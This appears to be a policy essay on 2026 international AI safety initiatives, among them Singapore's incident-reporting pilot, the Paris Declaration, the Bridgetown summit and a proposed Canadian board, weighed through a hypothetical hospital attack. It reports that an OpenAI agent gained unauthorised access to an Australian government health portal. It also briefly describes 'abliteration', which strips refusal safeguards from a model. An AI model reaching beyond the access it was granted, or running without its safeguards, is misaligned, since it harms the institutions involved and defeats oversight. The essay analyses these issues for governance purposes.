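Lee reports that Singapore's minister Tan Kiat How wants countries to agree on when to trigger extra safeguards, especially once tests show that a model has crossed an important capability threshold. His examples include limiting the tools a model can reach, monitoring it and making sure operators can intervene. These safeguards suit a model that a company runs on its own servers, but a gang with its own copy would turn them off.

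### Relying on international reporting and testing

Singapore's 2024 framework on generative AI covers the same nine topics as ASEAN's later guide. It acknowledges that the current science of model safety does not address every risk, and calls for more research and cooperation between safety institutes. A second framework, from January 2026, gives advice on AI agents. Neither framework puts duties on foreign developers, so Singapore has to influence them by other means.

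Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an incident-reporting pilot on 28 October. He pointed out that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses also see failures when they use the models. According to AsiaOne, participants would first agree on categories of incident, then explore how to exchange reports securely, and consider a wider framework only after learning what worked.

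Such a scheme could protect the second hospital. If investigators in Nairobi recovered the gang's tools, they could name the model, describe how it got into the network and warn Singapore the same day. The foreign developer could use their report to improve its next release, but it could not fix the copies people had already downloaded.

All this depends on the first hospital reporting the attack, which its managers may prefer to keep quiet. A participating country would probably need a national law requiring them to report it. It would also need staff who could preserve the evidence and understand a warning from elsewhere. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and only six in low-income ones. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most of them cannot have a team.

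### The September declaration

Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN General Assembly on 21 September. In it, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission call on companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they deploy a model. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

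The leaders did not define "frontier AI models" or set any of these thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the declaration isn't binding and creates no agency. Leaving out the details probably made the declaration easier to sign. But an institution cannot convene states over a threshold until somebody chooses one, and that choice would reopen the disputes over relative and absolute definitions.

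Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison works best before a model's release, when evaluators could examine the model inside the company. It works badly once the model's weights are published. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium because it is scarce and hard to produce, but anyone can copy published weights onto a few disks.

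The United States and China did not sign at launch. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Many analysts think a global standards body would have little effect without both countries' support, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which recounts Wall Street Journal reporting.

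They are probably right about a body that inspects developers, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. Incident reporting depends less on the US and Chinese governments, because victims can describe what happened on their own networks, so Singapore's pilot is more achievable than its proposal for a UN framework with common rules and testing standards. At the October meeting, attended by 22 countries and the European Commission, Wong also suggested that small groups of interested countries from different regions take the lead in developing practical tools and frameworks.

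### Paris, Bridgetown and Canada's proposed board

A second group signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. It is the new text most relevant to the hospital case because it covers altered models and cross-border harm. The developers who signed acknowledge the risk from removing safeguards, including through "abliteration", which edits a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing requests. They also promise ways to shut models down, but only models "within their control", which excludes the gang's copy.

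The governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. This could eventually help the patients' families, but it gives them no right to compensation yet. A court would also have to decide how much to blame a developer whose safeguards the gang removed. The nine companies on the original list include Mistral AI, which publishes open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which distributes them. No Chinese developer signed, although Chinese companies publish some of the most widely used open-weight models.

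The signatories want rapid alerts to prevent "cascading systemic risks". "Systemic" here is close to its financial meaning, and it fits an attack on a hospital that spreads to laboratories and pharmacies on the same network. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. A health ministry could use these findings to activate a trigger without testing any models itself, although the findings that matter most for defence may be too sensitive to publish.

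The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. There, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Head Topics reports that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions and would not be a treaty or a regulation.

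According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres mentioned common terminology, comparable assessments and help for countries to test AI in their local contexts among the aims. Agreeing on terms will take some work. If officials had to record on a shared form whether an incident involved a "systemic risk", an Indian official might think of a supply disruption, a Brazilian official of fundamental rights, and a European official of the most advanced models.

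Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. The board would evaluate models before release to check that they work as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Of the 2026 proposals, this one has the best timing for open-weight models, because the board would act while a developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

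On 3 December Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country urgently needed a global safety board but would not confirm that it would be set up (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). Days earlier, an apparent attack on government systems, which the government described as AI-enabled, had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Canada already had a national AI safety institute, so having experts to study models does not by itself prevent such attacks.

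### Which developing countries take part

The original signatories of the September declaration included Kenya, South Africa, Moldova, Kazakhstan and Türkiye, but no low-income country. Brazil, India and Vietnam were absent, and Singapore was the only ASEAN member. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* wrongly described Singapore as the only Asian signatory, although Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had also signed.

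The group had grown to 32 states and the European Commission by the Bridgetown summit. Membership of the other initiatives is less certain.

| Initiative | Developing countries involved | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September declaration | Kenya, South Africa, Moldova, Kazakhstan and Türkiye among the first signatories | Non-binding and open to more countries |
| Singapore's reporting pilot | Open to interested countries | Proposed |
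| Paris Declaration | Sierra Leone among the first nine states | Non-binding; 18 national leaders by President Macron's count |
| Bridgetown summit | Barbados as co-host, within a meeting of about 150 expected participants | Guterres has asked states for a framework within a year |
| Technology Stability Board | Not decided | Under discussion |

Countries take part in these meetings in different ways. Barbados helped to host one, so it could influence the agenda. Sierra Leone signed a declaration alongside companies whose revenues may be larger than its economy. Signing a declaration does not give a country any results from model tests. Kenya has a further advantage because it was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which tests models jointly.

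Canada's choice of the Financial Stability Board as a model could leave many countries out. The Board's members include Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa, its only African member, but not Vietnam or Kenya. A technology board with the same members could test AI models that affect everyone, while most countries would learn the results second-hand. The UN is slower but more inclusive. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

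### Whose priorities these are

Northern European leaders wrote the September declaration, and American developers' warnings and accidents prompted much of the concern behind it. One could therefore object that poorer countries are adopting other people's priorities. KT Press' *Kagame Co-Chairs Global Commission Pushing for AI Benefits to Reach Everyone* (2026) reports that Rwanda's president co-chairs a commission with a different central concern, that AI will widen inequality, partly because about 2.2 billion people are still offline. A government that wants to connect schools to the internet may reasonably resent being asked to spend the money on studying rogue agents.

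Companies may also shape the agenda to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned against letting a few Silicon Valley firms set standards that keep competitors out (CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026)). Cohere is one of those competitors, so he has an interest too, but the same standards could also hurt a start-up in Lagos or São Paulo. Microsoft would earn money from a faster spread of AI in the global South, which its president, Brad Smith, argued was needed when he spoke in Bridgetown (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

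Diplomacy also takes up scarce staff. Between July and November 2026, officials could attend meetings in Geneva, New York, Paris and Bridgetown, as well as the online one. A ministry with two AI specialists could lose one of them to travel and preparation for much of the autumn. That loss would be far harder for Sierra Leone to manage than for Brazil or India.

The main reply is that these countries bear harms they did not cause. Lee reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. Australia had no control over how OpenAI ran its tests. Low-income countries would be in the same position, with less ability to respond. Even people who are offline could be affected, because they may need a hospital that keeps its records on a computer.

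Concern also extends beyond the signatories. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That is about 70% of the UN's members. But the figure does not separate leaders who fear losing control of AI from those who fear missing out on its benefits, so it cannot show that the September declaration represents most countries' priorities.

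Countries harmed by frontier AI have a claim on the countries and companies that cause the harm, but this does not oblige a country such as Vietnam to regulate frontier developers as the EU does. Island states, which emitted very little carbon dioxide, similarly ask large emitters to cut emissions and help pay for sea walls. For AI, the equivalent requests are for independent tests before release, prompt warnings, compensation, and money for response teams. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity-building, and participants in Bridgetown suggested shared regional computing centres.

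The objection about imported priorities is therefore strongest against copied thresholds and much weaker against incident reporting and hospital security. Emmanuel Macron suggested in Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain market access. The EU could make that threat effectively, but a small country would probably just lose access to the product unless it acted with its neighbours.

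Poorer countries can also change what the reporting schemes measure. The pilot's categories could include any serious attack in which investigators suspect AI, with a field on the form for how sure they are. If the categories covered only agents that escape from a laboratory, a hospital in Freetown could not report losing its records in an attack that used a downloaded model. Kenya or Sierra Leone could lead the drafting of the form through the small cross-regional groups Wong suggests, before richer countries settle it.
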